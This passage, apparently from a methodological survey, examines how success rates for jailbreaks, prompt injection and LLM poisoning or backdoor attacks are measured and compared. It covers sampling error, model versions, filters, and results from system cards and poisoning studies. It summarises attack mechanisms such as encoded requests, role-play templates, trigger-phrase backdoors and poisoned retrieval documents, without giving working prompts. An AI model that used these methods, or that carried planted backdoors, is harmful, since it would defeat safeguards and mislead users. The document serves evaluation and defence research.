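Most of that 0.425 comes from the number of rounds. PAIR works by revising failed prompts, so a one-round version hardly uses its method. With three rounds, the three instruction sets have a mean success rate of 59%, and the variant sensitivity falls to (69 − 59)/69 = 0.145, so the choice of instructions matters much less than a reader would think from the 0.425 alone.

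The union has a similar problem, because trying all three sets of instructions also gives the attacker three times as many attempts. Maple and colleagues conclude that the instructions complement one another by succeeding on different requests. If the three sets of successes overlapped only by chance, the union would be 49% after one round (1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76) and 93% after three. If each set of instructions specialised in particular requests, the union should be higher than that, but the measured figures were 48% and 88%. To test whether variety helps, researchers would need to run the best instructions three times and compare that union with 88%.

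The second attack in the study, bijection learning, teaches the target a substitution code through worked examples and then sends the request in that code. The team tried 36 combinations of the number of letters changed by the code and the number of examples given to the target.

| Target | Best (%) | Mean (%) | Variant sensitivity | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81 | 15.9 | 0.80 | 100 |
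| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 0.86 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 43 |

These gaps are much larger than PAIR's, but the mean includes many settings that never worked. A team could raise any attack's variant sensitivity by adding more settings that fail. On all three models, the best result also came from the setting that, by the paper's definition, leaves all 26 letters unchanged. The request was therefore not in code, so the 81% on Mistral-7B is weak evidence of how well the code hides a request. The paper gives no clean success rate, which would show how often a plain request works.

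If attackers will use the best setting, the best rate is the one that matters. Maple and colleagues accept that this rate is useful, but argue that the union is more relevant to defenders because a determined attacker will try several settings. The appropriate figure depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has already found the best setting can expect roughly the best rate, and one who picks a setting at random can expect the mean. Even the best rate is slightly overstated if researchers choose the setting on the same requests they use to report it, because its lead may be partly luck.

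The helper model is also a setting. *SoK* tested ABJ with four helpers and changed nothing else. The success rates ranged from 27% to 61%, with a variant sensitivity of 0.29. Picking the best helper for each request gives the union coverage, 88%. The two OpenAI helpers had nearly the same success rate, 44% and 42%, but shared only 18 successes, about as many as chance would produce. A paper that reported only one of them would give a reasonable idea of the other's success rate but a poor idea of which requests it would succeed on.

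### Sampling error

A success rate also depends on which requests happen to be in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the requests as a random sample from a much larger population of possible ones. If the measured rate is *r*, from *n* independent requests, its standard error is

SE = √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

and an approximate 95% confidence interval is *r* ± 1.96 × SE. For a rate of 50% on 50 requests, the standard error is √(0.25/50) = 0.071. The interval is about 14 points either way, from 36% to 64%.

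| Number of requests | Example | Interval at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Chao's selection from AdvBench | ± 14 points |
| 100 | JailbreakBench | ± 10 points |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | ± 5.5 points |
| 400 | HarmBench test set | ± 5 points |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many requests. The approximation is rough for small sets, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it for sets of more than about 100 questions. It fails at 0%, where it gives an interval with no width. An attack with a true success rate of 5.8% would score 0 out of 50 about one time in 20, so a score of zero on 50 requests doesn't rule out a rate of several per cent.

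The requests must also be independent. If a set contains several versions of the same question, a model that answers one will probably answer the others, so the set provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller recommends grouping related questions when calculating the standard error. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, grouping them raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. AdvBench probably has the same problem to some degree, because it includes two dozen requests about bombs.

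Repeated responses to one request aren't independent either, so a team with 50 requests and 100 responses to each can't put *n* = 5,000 into the formula. Averaging the responses makes the one-attempt rate more precise, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, the requests' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two responses per request reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Even at that limit, the interval for 50 requests would be about 8 points either way. Taking the best response instead of the average replaces the one-attempt rate with a best-of-*K* rate.

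Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, because this may change the rate being measured. For example, suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of 1, it gets two-thirds right on average. At zero, it always gives its more likely answer, and its score rises to three-quarters. Likewise, a jailbreak can have a different success rate at zero than at a chatbot's normal temperature.

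### Comparing two attacks on the same requests

The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. If two teams use separate sets of requests, the standard error of the difference is

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and attack B on 48 of another 100. The difference is 12 points, with an interval from about −2 to 26, so B could be the better attack.

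If both attacks used the same 100 requests, researchers can compare them one request at a time. Suppose the results were:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 42 | 18 |
| A fails | 6 | 34 |

The rates are still 60% and 48%. But the attacks had the same outcome on 76 requests, which say nothing about which is better. The comparison depends on the other 24, where A won 18 times and B six times. Miller's paired formula uses the difference on each request, which is 1, 0 or −1, and divides the variance of those differences by *n*:

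SE of paired difference = √((0.24 − 0.12²) / 100) = 0.047

The interval is now about 9 points either way, from 3 to 21, and no longer includes zero. Pairing helps whenever the same requests tend to be easy or hard for both attacks, and it needs no extra runs if the team has saved the result for each request. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends pairing in general. Readers usually can't pair the results themselves, because most papers publish only the totals.

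The reversal that Nguyen and colleagues found is large enough to be clear even without pairing the results by request. With 50 requests, the original 32-point lead has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the revised 50-point lead has one of about 17. The team doesn't claim statistical significance because it ran each test only once, and these margins account only for the choice of requests, not for variation between runs.

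*SoK* compares results on the same 100 requests. To get an interval for each difference, it draws 10,000 random samples of those requests, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. Open and closed models differ by 0.8 points in their rate of newly harmful answers, but the interval runs from −2.8 to 1.3 (closed minus open), so the true difference could easily be zero. The GradSafe defence lowered attack success by 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.2, so its effect is small but probably real for the combinations tested. The interval can be this narrow because the comparison is paired and averages over many attacks and models.

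Those intervals also leave out the variation between runs, because every random sample reuses the same saved responses. Measuring that variation requires running the attacks again.

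## The target model: why the same attack scores differently

Running an attack again gives a comparable result only if the target is the same, and survey tables rarely include enough information to check this. If a table lists the target as "GPT-4", the researchers could have used any of several versions that OpenAI released under that name, with whatever instructions and settings they chose.

### What a model name leaves out

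Chouldechova and colleagues write a target's response as

*R* = *L*(*P*; *φ*)

where *L* is the system, *P* is the prompt and *φ* is the configuration, which includes the system prompt, the temperature and the limit on response length. A jailbreak can alter *P* or *φ*. A table that gives only the model's name identifies *L* at best.

The chat template and the length limit are easily overlooked parts of the configuration. A chat model needs its input in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Hosted services add the template automatically, but researchers who download a model have to supply the right one. The length limit can cut off a response before it reaches any harmful detail. *SoK* set the limit at 512 tokens.

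A single name can also cover two models. *SoK* lists its target only as "gpt-5.2", but according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the GPT-5.2 family includes GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Anthropic, by contrast, uses two names for one model, describing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of it, with Fable 5 as the version for general use.

The model that researchers name may not be the one that answers. Fable 5's safeguards can pass a request to an older Opus model, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions go to Opus 4.8. A team that tested Fable 5 on biology requests could therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 for part of the test. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs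 hadn't come from Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. A log of which model answered each request would help to settle such disputes.

### Versions and dates

An attack's success rate can change when a provider switches a model name to a newer version. Chu and colleagues ran 12 black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the name "GPT-3.5" to a newer version. Success rates then tended to fall for every attack except PAIR, and role-play templates and most encodings largely stopped working. The name "GPT-4" referred to the same version throughout, and its results were steadier.

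The 99% success rate that the paper reports for the AIM template on GPT-3.5 therefore probably comes from the older version. It does not hold for the version that replaced it, which is also called GPT-3.5.

Success rates also changed slightly between tests under the same version name. Chu's team suspects that OpenAI made small, unannounced updates. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the changes, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

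For this reason, *SoK* timestamps every result on a hosted model and treats it as a measurement from that date. Researchers can repeat a test on a downloaded model exactly with the same random seeds, hardware and software. With a hosted model, the company controls the version and the filters, and can withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export-control directive, while the security company 0DIN was testing Fable 5 against a catalogue of known jailbreaks. 0DIN had found 11 that worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN sees real progress in these numbers but calls the 11 a minimum because the test ended early. Some of the drop from 91 may come from the shorter test.

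New versions of a model now arrive within weeks. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has two entries for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Luna, which it had first documented in September.

Older open-weight models avoid this problem, which is one reason researchers still use them. Vicuna dates from March 2023 and Llama 2 from July 2023, yet Nguyen's team tested attacks on both in October 2026. Results on these models are easy to repeat and to compare with earlier papers. But success against Llama 2, a model more than three years old, is weak evidence that an attack works on current products. Success rates also differ between old models. In tests by Chu and colleagues, the average success rate over 17 attacks was 72% on Vicuna and 36% on Llama 2, although both versions had seven billion parameters.

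### Instructions and filters around the model

A system prompt can change an attack's success rate without any change to the model. Chu's team tested Self-Reminder, which surrounds the user's message with a reminder to respond responsibly. It lowered the success rate of each of the 16 attacks tested by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Other safety instructions have less predictable effects. The RPO defence in *SoK*, an optimised instruction added to the prompt, cut the success rates of GPTFUZZER and I-FSJ by 36.2 points each on the open models. But it raised the rates of four other attacks, including GCG, by 14.6 to 25.5 points. When no attack was used, 19.5% of requests got a safe answer without the instruction but a harmful one with it.

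Filters outside the model can have larger effects. The table shows the average success rates Chu and colleagues reported with different filters. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, PromptGuard is a small classifier that checks prompts, and Llama Guard 3 is a larger safety classifier.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Perplexity filter (%) | PromptGuard (%) | Llama Guard 3 (%) | All eight defences (%) |
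|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87 | 87 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 70 | 70 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| TAP | 65 | 65 | 59 | 38 | 19 |
| DrAttack | 63 | 63 | 57 | 41 | 36 |
| GCG | 57 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 2 |
| Translation into Zulu | 30 | 4 | 29 | 24 | 4 |

LAA has the highest success rate when the model has no defence, TAP when it has PromptGuard, and DrAttack when it has Llama Guard 3 or all eight defences. The perplexity filter stops most GCG prompts, which often look like nonsense, but has no effect on the four attacks above GCG in the table.

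A filter can also produce a very low success rate by blocking almost everything, including harmless answers. *SoK* tested a crude output filter that looks for refusals and forbidden phrases. It reduced the average success rate on the six closed models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered their accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to 28.6%.

Commercial filters make the same trade-off less drastically. Anthropic can adjust how clearly safe a request must look before its classifiers let it through, and it set a stricter margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A stricter margin blocks more attacks and more harmless requests, so a fall in the success rate between two Claude models could come partly from the filter. In a study of hosted models, "no defence" means that the researchers added none, though the company may already have had its own.

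### Clean rate, lift, induced harm and suppression

Even with a fully specified target, a success rate mixes two things: how readily the model answers harmful requests anyway, and what the attack changes. To separate them, *SoK* compares the responses to each request with and without the attack, using four measures:

- The clean success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer with no attack.
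- Lift is the success rate under attack minus the clean success rate.
- Induced harm is the share of requests that get a safe answer without the attack and a harmful one with it.
- Suppression is the share of requests that get a harmful answer without the attack and a safe one with it.

Ministral-8B shows why all four are useful. It answered 55.2% of the requests harmfully when asked plainly, but only 24.8% on average under the 16 black-box attacks. In round numbers, for 100 requests, the average attack had these results:

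| | Harmful under attack | Safe under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful when asked plainly | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| Safe when asked plainly | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The attack gained nine harmful answers and lost 39, for a lift of −30 points. In general,

lift = induced harm − suppression

An attacker who wanted harmful answers from Ministral-8B would usually have done better to ask plainly.

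The next table lists the results for all 11 targets under the black-box attacks, ordered by average success rate. The published figures can differ from the values the formula gives by a few tenths of a point because of rounding and missing labels.

| Target | Clean rate (%) | Average under attack (%) | Lift (points) | Induced harm (%) | Suppression (%) | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
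| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | +4.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 | GPTFUZZER, 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0 | 9.2 | +6.2 | 8.8 | 2.5 | DRA, 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 11.0 | +10.0 | 10.7 | 0.7 | CodeChameleon, 68.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2 | 24.8 | −30.5 | 8.7 | 38.9 | GPTFUZZER, 71.0% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0 | 29.5 | +11.5 | 22.4 | 10.8 | GPTFUZZER, 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 38.9 | +26.9 | 31.7 | 4.8 | CodeChameleon, 94.0% |
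| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 39.4 | −1.6 | 20.2 | 21.8 | GPTFUZZER, 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 44.0 | +30.0 | 35.9 | 5.9 | GPTFUZZER, 97.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26.0 | 46.1 | +20.1 | 29.8 | 9.6 | CodeChameleon, 86.0% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0 | 46.4 | −5.6 | 18.8 | 24.4 | GPTFUZZER, 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 | 49.2 | +29.2 | 36.8 | 7.5 | DRA, 91.0% |

Lift can be close to zero even when an attack changes many answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks changed the answers to about a fifth of the requests from safe to harmful and to slightly more than a fifth from harmful to safe. These changes nearly cancelled out, so lift was only −1.6 points.

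An attack can only induce harm on requests the model would otherwise handle safely, so induced harm can make an already unsafe model look robust. Without an attack, Gemini 3 Flash handled 97 of the 100 requests safely and Ministral-8B only about 45. The average attack broke about 9% of Gemini's safe answers and 19% of Ministral's, yet their induced harm rates were nearly the same, at 8.8% and 8.7%.

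Induced harm was nearly equal on open and closed models, but the same adjustment shows a difference. As a share of the requests that the models handled safely when asked plainly, induced harm was about 33% on the open models and 23% on the closed ones, so it was easier to turn safe answers into harmful ones on the open models.

The choice of requests affects these figures too. Half the requests in *SoK* were ones that models often answer harmfully without an attack, so there were many harmful answers that an attack could suppress. If the target always refuses the requests in a set, suppression is impossible, so lift equals induced harm.

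Chance can also produce induced harm and suppression. If a model answers a request harmfully half the time, two plain attempts will go from safe to harmful 25% of the time and from harmful to safe another 25%. *SoK* limits this by running its targets at temperature zero. Judge errors that vary by target could distort all four measures.

### Weak models and resistant models

Suppression is a sign of resistance only when the model recognises the attack and refuses. It can also happen because the model fails to understand the altered request.

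*SoK* describes cases of the first kind, in which a model answered a harmful request when asked plainly but couldn't read it when it was written as code, a picture made of characters, or reversed text. The averages for the open models fit this explanation, since attacks that transform, split or conceal the request suppressed more harmful answers than attacks in which a helper model searches for a wording. But suppression was still 16.1% for the helper-model attacks, whose prompts are mostly in ordinary language, so difficulty with strange formats can't explain all of it. Some rewritten prompts may have drifted away from the harmful request.

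Ministral-8B's low average is therefore poor evidence of resistance. GPTFUZZER, which doesn't use an encoding, succeeded on 71% of requests against it.

The results from Chu and colleagues include clearer examples of both kinds of failure. AIM is a role-play template in plain English. The attack they call Combination uses Base64 encoding with instructions about the form of the answer.

| Target | No attack (%) | AIM (%) | Combination (%) |
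|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52 | 99 | 13 |
| Llama 3 | 39 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 38 | 62 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 100 | 78 |

Vicuna complied with almost every AIM request, so its 13% success rate under Combination is more likely to come from trouble with the encoding than from caution. Llama 3 can read plain English and often answered the questions without an attack, so its 0% under AIM seems to come from refusing the template. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 could apparently follow the encoded requests, which made them more vulnerable to Combination than the weaker models.

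Chu's team found a similar reaction in Llama 3.1. The 17 attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the plain questions, and the team suggests that jailbreak wording itself makes the model more likely to refuse. This resistance applies mainly to attacks that look like known jailbreaks, and LAA still succeeded 55% of the time.

In future studies, researchers could separate the two explanations by sending harmless requests through the same encoding and checking whether the model answers them correctly. If it fails on those too, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the model is safe.

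### How the choice of attacks changes the ranking

No single attack was strongest on every target in *SoK*, so the ranking of models depends on which attacks the test includes. GPT-5.2 had a lower average success rate than Gemini 3 Flash but a higher worst-case rate. GPTFUZZER accounts for more than half of GPT-5.2's average. The average over the other 15 attacks is about 2.2%, and a reader who saw only those results might think that published jailbreaks hardly work on the model.

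GPT-4.1 also has a lower average success rate than DeepSeek-V3 but a higher worst case. Qwen3-8B ranks eighth of the 11 models by average and last by worst case. Some of these reversals are small enough to be due to chance, since each rate comes from 100 requests.

The average also depends on how many weak attacks a team includes. Adding ten outdated jailbreaks would make every modern model look safer. The worst case is closer to what a well-informed attacker could achieve, though it often comes from a single run of one attack and can't include attacks the team didn't try.

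### Are larger models safer?

These two studies give little support to the idea that larger models are generally safer. In both, attacks had the highest average success rate against DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. In *SoK*, that rate was higher than for any of the five small open models.

Models of similar size can also differ greatly. The 12 attacks that Chu and colleagues ran on every target had an average success rate of 75% on DeepSeek-V3, 69% on Vicuna (seven billion parameters) and only 20% on Llama 3.1 (eight billion). Safety training seems more likely than the extra billion parameters to explain the gap between Vicuna and Llama 3.1.

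There is some evidence on the other side. The three models with the lowest averages in *SoK* were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which are probably much larger than the small open models. However, their developers don't publish their sizes, and the models also differ in safety training and surrounding filters. A fair test would use several sizes of one model family with the same training. Earlier research cited in *SoK* found that scale alone doesn't consistently improve robustness, but that larger models learn more efficiently from training on attacks.

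A larger model may thus be easier to make safe without being safer by default. It can also follow more complicated instructions, which gives attackers more ways to attack it. Translation into Zulu succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5, 76% on GPT-4 and 49% on DeepSeek-V3, but at most 21% on the other six models that Chu's team tested.

When a helper model writes the attack prompts, using a stronger helper doesn't necessarily raise the success rate. *SoK*'s comparison of ABJ's helpers shows no advantage for stronger models, even after leaving out the requests that the helpers refused to work on. On the remaining requests, ABJ succeeded 48.8% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 50.0% with the much weaker GPT-4o mini, and the older Vicuna-13B still beat both. A stronger helper might be an advantage against a harder target or in an attack that needs more planning.

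### The rates that developers publish

AI companies test their own models and report some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four kinds of test relevant here:

| Test | Attacks | Attempts | Production safeguards | What the card reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks | Prompts written by attacker models | Each prompt counts separately | Off | Share of attacks refused |
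| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Attackers that adapt to the replies | Up to *n* | Off | Share of cases with no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts |
| Indirect prompt injection, internal | An automated attacker, GPT-Red | Average per query | Not specified | 99.79% resisted |
| Indirect prompt injection, Gray Swan | 1,810 selected attacks | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% attack success |

The first three tests report the defender's success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. For the multi-turn test, the attack success rate is a best-of-*n* rate.

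The two prompt injection results for GPT-6 Astra give attack success rates that differ by a factor of about 40. One is a defender success rate of 99.79%, which means 0.21% of attacks succeeded. The other is an attack success rate of 8.5%, from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems. The attacks were different, and Gray Swan counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts worked. Someone comparing models from different developers could make GPT-6 Astra look very good or fairly ordinary, depending on which result they chose.

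The jailbreak tests measured the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product. OpenAI says these classifiers make the model much harder to jailbreak, so the results probably overstate the risk from the full product. An outside team that attacks ChatGPT measures the model and its classifiers together.

The fixed jailbreak test also favours the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that low refusal rates are to be expected for those earlier models, so some of Astra's lead could come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training, to check whether Astra had only learned the attacks it was trained on. This check is useful, but it doesn't remove Astra's advantage over the older models.

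Anthropic's 319-page card for Fable 5 also reports attack success. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card, adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time on Fable 5 and 2.09% on Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The meaning of 0.41% depends on the denominator. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model was very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts, and every scenario was equally difficult, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed

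1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

of the time.

Outside researchers can compare versions more consistently by fixing everything except the target. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a team at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. The same five judge models checked every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. A change of judge therefore can't explain a difference between the three targets, though the judges could still make more mistakes on one model than another.

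A developer's published figures can change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update its model cards, for example with new evaluations. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in its first month and advises against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies, test data and graders change. The card's figures for older models may also come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released, so the 27.0% success rate for Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol may not apply to the model as it was at launch.

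## Success rates for poisoning and backdoor attacks

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks on finished models. In poisoning and backdoor studies, researchers usually train the target model themselves on data they have tampered with, then measure how often the planted behaviour appears. A 99% success rate for a backdoor therefore measures something different from a 99% success rate for a jailbreak, even if a survey lists both in the same table.

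### What a backdoor success rate measures

A 99% success rate for a jailbreak means that an existing model gave harmful answers to 99% of the test requests. For a backdoor, it means that a model the researchers poisoned for the experiment showed the planted behaviour on 99% of the inputs containing the trigger. The backdoor rate does not measure how likely an attacker is to get poisoned data past any filters and into the training set, or how likely the trigger is to appear later in the model's input. If researchers fine-tune Llama on poisoned data and report 99%, the result applies to their copy, and the version Meta publishes is unchanged.

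A team can also get a high rate by ruining the model. In the film-review test by Cheng and colleagues, where the attacker wants triggered sentences labelled positive, a model that labelled every sentence positive would score 100%. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences would be only about 50% if half of them are positive, which would expose the problem. A backdoor's success rate therefore needs other figures beside it:

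- Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does on inputs without the trigger.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- The poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents in the training data.
- The poison rate is the poison count divided by the total number of training examples. Some papers divide poisoned tokens by all tokens instead.
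- Persistence is the success rate that remains after a further change to the model, such as more training on clean data.

In one test from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the triggered requests and none of the untriggered ones. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, meaning that a similar phrase set off the backdoor 7% of the time.

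The measured effect of poisoning on clean performance also depends on the baseline. That model answered 75% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a science test, down from 95% before fine-tuning. But a model that the team fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison scored only 50%, so the fine-tuning itself lowered the score. An unpoisoned model with the same training is therefore the better baseline.

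Success rates need a baseline too. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tests 12 attacks on two models that take both images and text, and reports the rates with and without the trigger. In one test on LLaVA-1.5, a jailbreak backdoor with an image trigger had a success rate of 32.3%. The poisoned model complied 26.1% of the time without the trigger, and the unpoisoned model 35.6%. The backdoor had almost no effect, but a reader couldn't tell that from the 32.3% alone. With a text trigger, the rate rose from 0% to 99.7%.

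### Altering the data or controlling the training

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, by Neil Fendley and colleagues, covers 65 papers and describes each attack by which examples the attacker alters, what trigger they use, what behaviour they plant and how they deliver the attack. Delivery matters most for comparing success rates. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the data and the victim trains the model in the usual way. In what Fendley's team call model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

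*BackdoorVLM* expresses the difference as a formula for what training minimises:

total loss = clean loss + *λ* × backdoor loss

The clean loss measures errors on ordinary examples, and the backdoor loss measures failures to produce the planted behaviour. An attacker who alters only the data has to accept the victim's loss function and *λ* = 1, while one who controls training can raise *λ* or design a special loss. So two papers can report success rates for the same trigger and behaviour even though one attacker had far more control than the other. This distinction isn't always clear, because many data-poisoning papers assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and uses this knowledge to check that the attack will work.

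Attackers can poison data at several stages. Pretraining data is the easiest to reach, since much of it comes from the public web. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of captioned images. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of them, but an attacker may need a contractor's access or a popular public dataset to add them.

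Preference data, the comparisons that teach a model which responses people prefer, seems harder to poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* describes one attack that needed to poison at least 5% of this data, which its developers thought might be impractical, and a later one that needed to poison as little as 1%.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of the preference pairs for two models to make them speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. On new prompts, the planted behaviour appeared 30% of the time in one model and 7% in the other. But both had learned the preference, giving the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs. Counting preferences instead of written responses could therefore have given a success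 rate of about 99% for both models.

### White-box and black-box poisoners

The access labels also mean something different in poisoning attacks. Cheng and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the user's training data and model, perhaps because the user has outsourced the training. A grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture and the user's task, but not the data or method the user will fine-tune with. A black-box attacker has access only to the model or to public data.

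In a jailbreak table, "black-box" means that the attacker can only send text and read replies. Several of the black-box attackers in this review instead retrain a pre-trained model and release it. They control every parameter of that model, but are called black-box because they don't know what tasks the victim will later use it for.

These rows from the review's benchmark show some of the range:

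| Work | Access | Method | Success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Black-box | Backdoor in a pre-trained model, for any task | 100.0 | 91.40 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Black-box | Backdoor in a pre-trained model, for any task | 65.25 | 91.31 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Grey-box | The prompt itself acts as the trigger | 100.0 | 91.68 |
| Cai and colleagues | Grey-box | Backdoor in a learned prompt | 99.31 | 87.50 |
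| Huang and colleagues | White-box | Altered tokenizer, with no training | 81.25 | 90.23 |
| Yan and colleagues | White-box | Small word changes, with correct labels | 62.80 | 91.80 |

Across the benchmark's 28 rows, the mean success rate is 93.0% for white-box attacks, 98.4% for grey-box and 81.4% for black-box. According to the review's text, white-box attacks perform best, but these averages don't support that. They don't show that grey-box access is better either, because there are only six grey-box attacks and the methods differ. Many of the white-box attacks are also designed to be hard to notice, which may lower their success rates.

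The review doesn't apply the labels consistently. By its own definition, someone who poisons a pre-trained model that users will later fine-tune is a grey-box attacker, but its table marks two such attacks as white-box. None of the three labels fits someone who plants documents on the web and never touches the model. NIST's separate category for control of training data describes that attacker better.

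### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

Many assistants search a document store for material related to the user's question and add the best matches to the prompt. An attacker who can add documents to the store can influence the answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites one such attack, PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each target question.

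Sources disagree about whether attacks on retrieval are poisoning. Fendley's team count only attacks on training or fine-tuning, so their review excludes retrieval attacks. Cheng and colleagues include retrieval among the places where an attacker can plant a backdoor. NIST's definition of indirect prompt injection also covers retrieval attacks that use documents with hidden instructions.

Suppose someone adds a page to a company's document store with an instruction for the assistant to recommend a particular supplier. Like a poisoner, the attacker has tampered with stored data before anyone asks a question, but the model's parameters are unchanged and deleting the page ends the attack. Judged by when the attacker acted and what they changed, this is prompt injection delivered through a poisoned store.

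If the page contained no instructions, only a false claim that the supplier had won an award, "retrieval poisoning" would be a better name for the attack than "prompt injection". The model would be using its sources as intended, but the sources would be wrong. Either page would become data poisoning in the strict sense if a developer later used it to train a model. An attack on the search model itself would also count as data poisoning, and Cheng and colleagues mention one that trains a retriever to spread misinformation.

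The success rate of a retrieval attack combines two steps:

success rate = share of questions that retrieve the document × share of those on which the model does what the attacker wants

If the search returns the poisoned document for 60% of the target questions and the model then follows it 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 54% of the time. A test that puts the document straight into the prompt measures only the second step and would give a success rate of 90%.

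### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means far more poisoned documents for a larger model. Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers need that many.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. Each received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training, and the team ran every version with three random seeds:

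8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table shows this total as a share of the standard dataset for each model size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents |
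|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, matching the smallest model's rate would have taken about 5,400. A survey that listed only poison rates would make the attack on the largest model look 20 times as efficient as the attack on the smallest, although both used the same number of poisoned documents.

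The study tested only three poison counts, so the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could differ between model sizes. That range is still narrow compared with the growth in training data, so the word "near-constant" in the title is justified.

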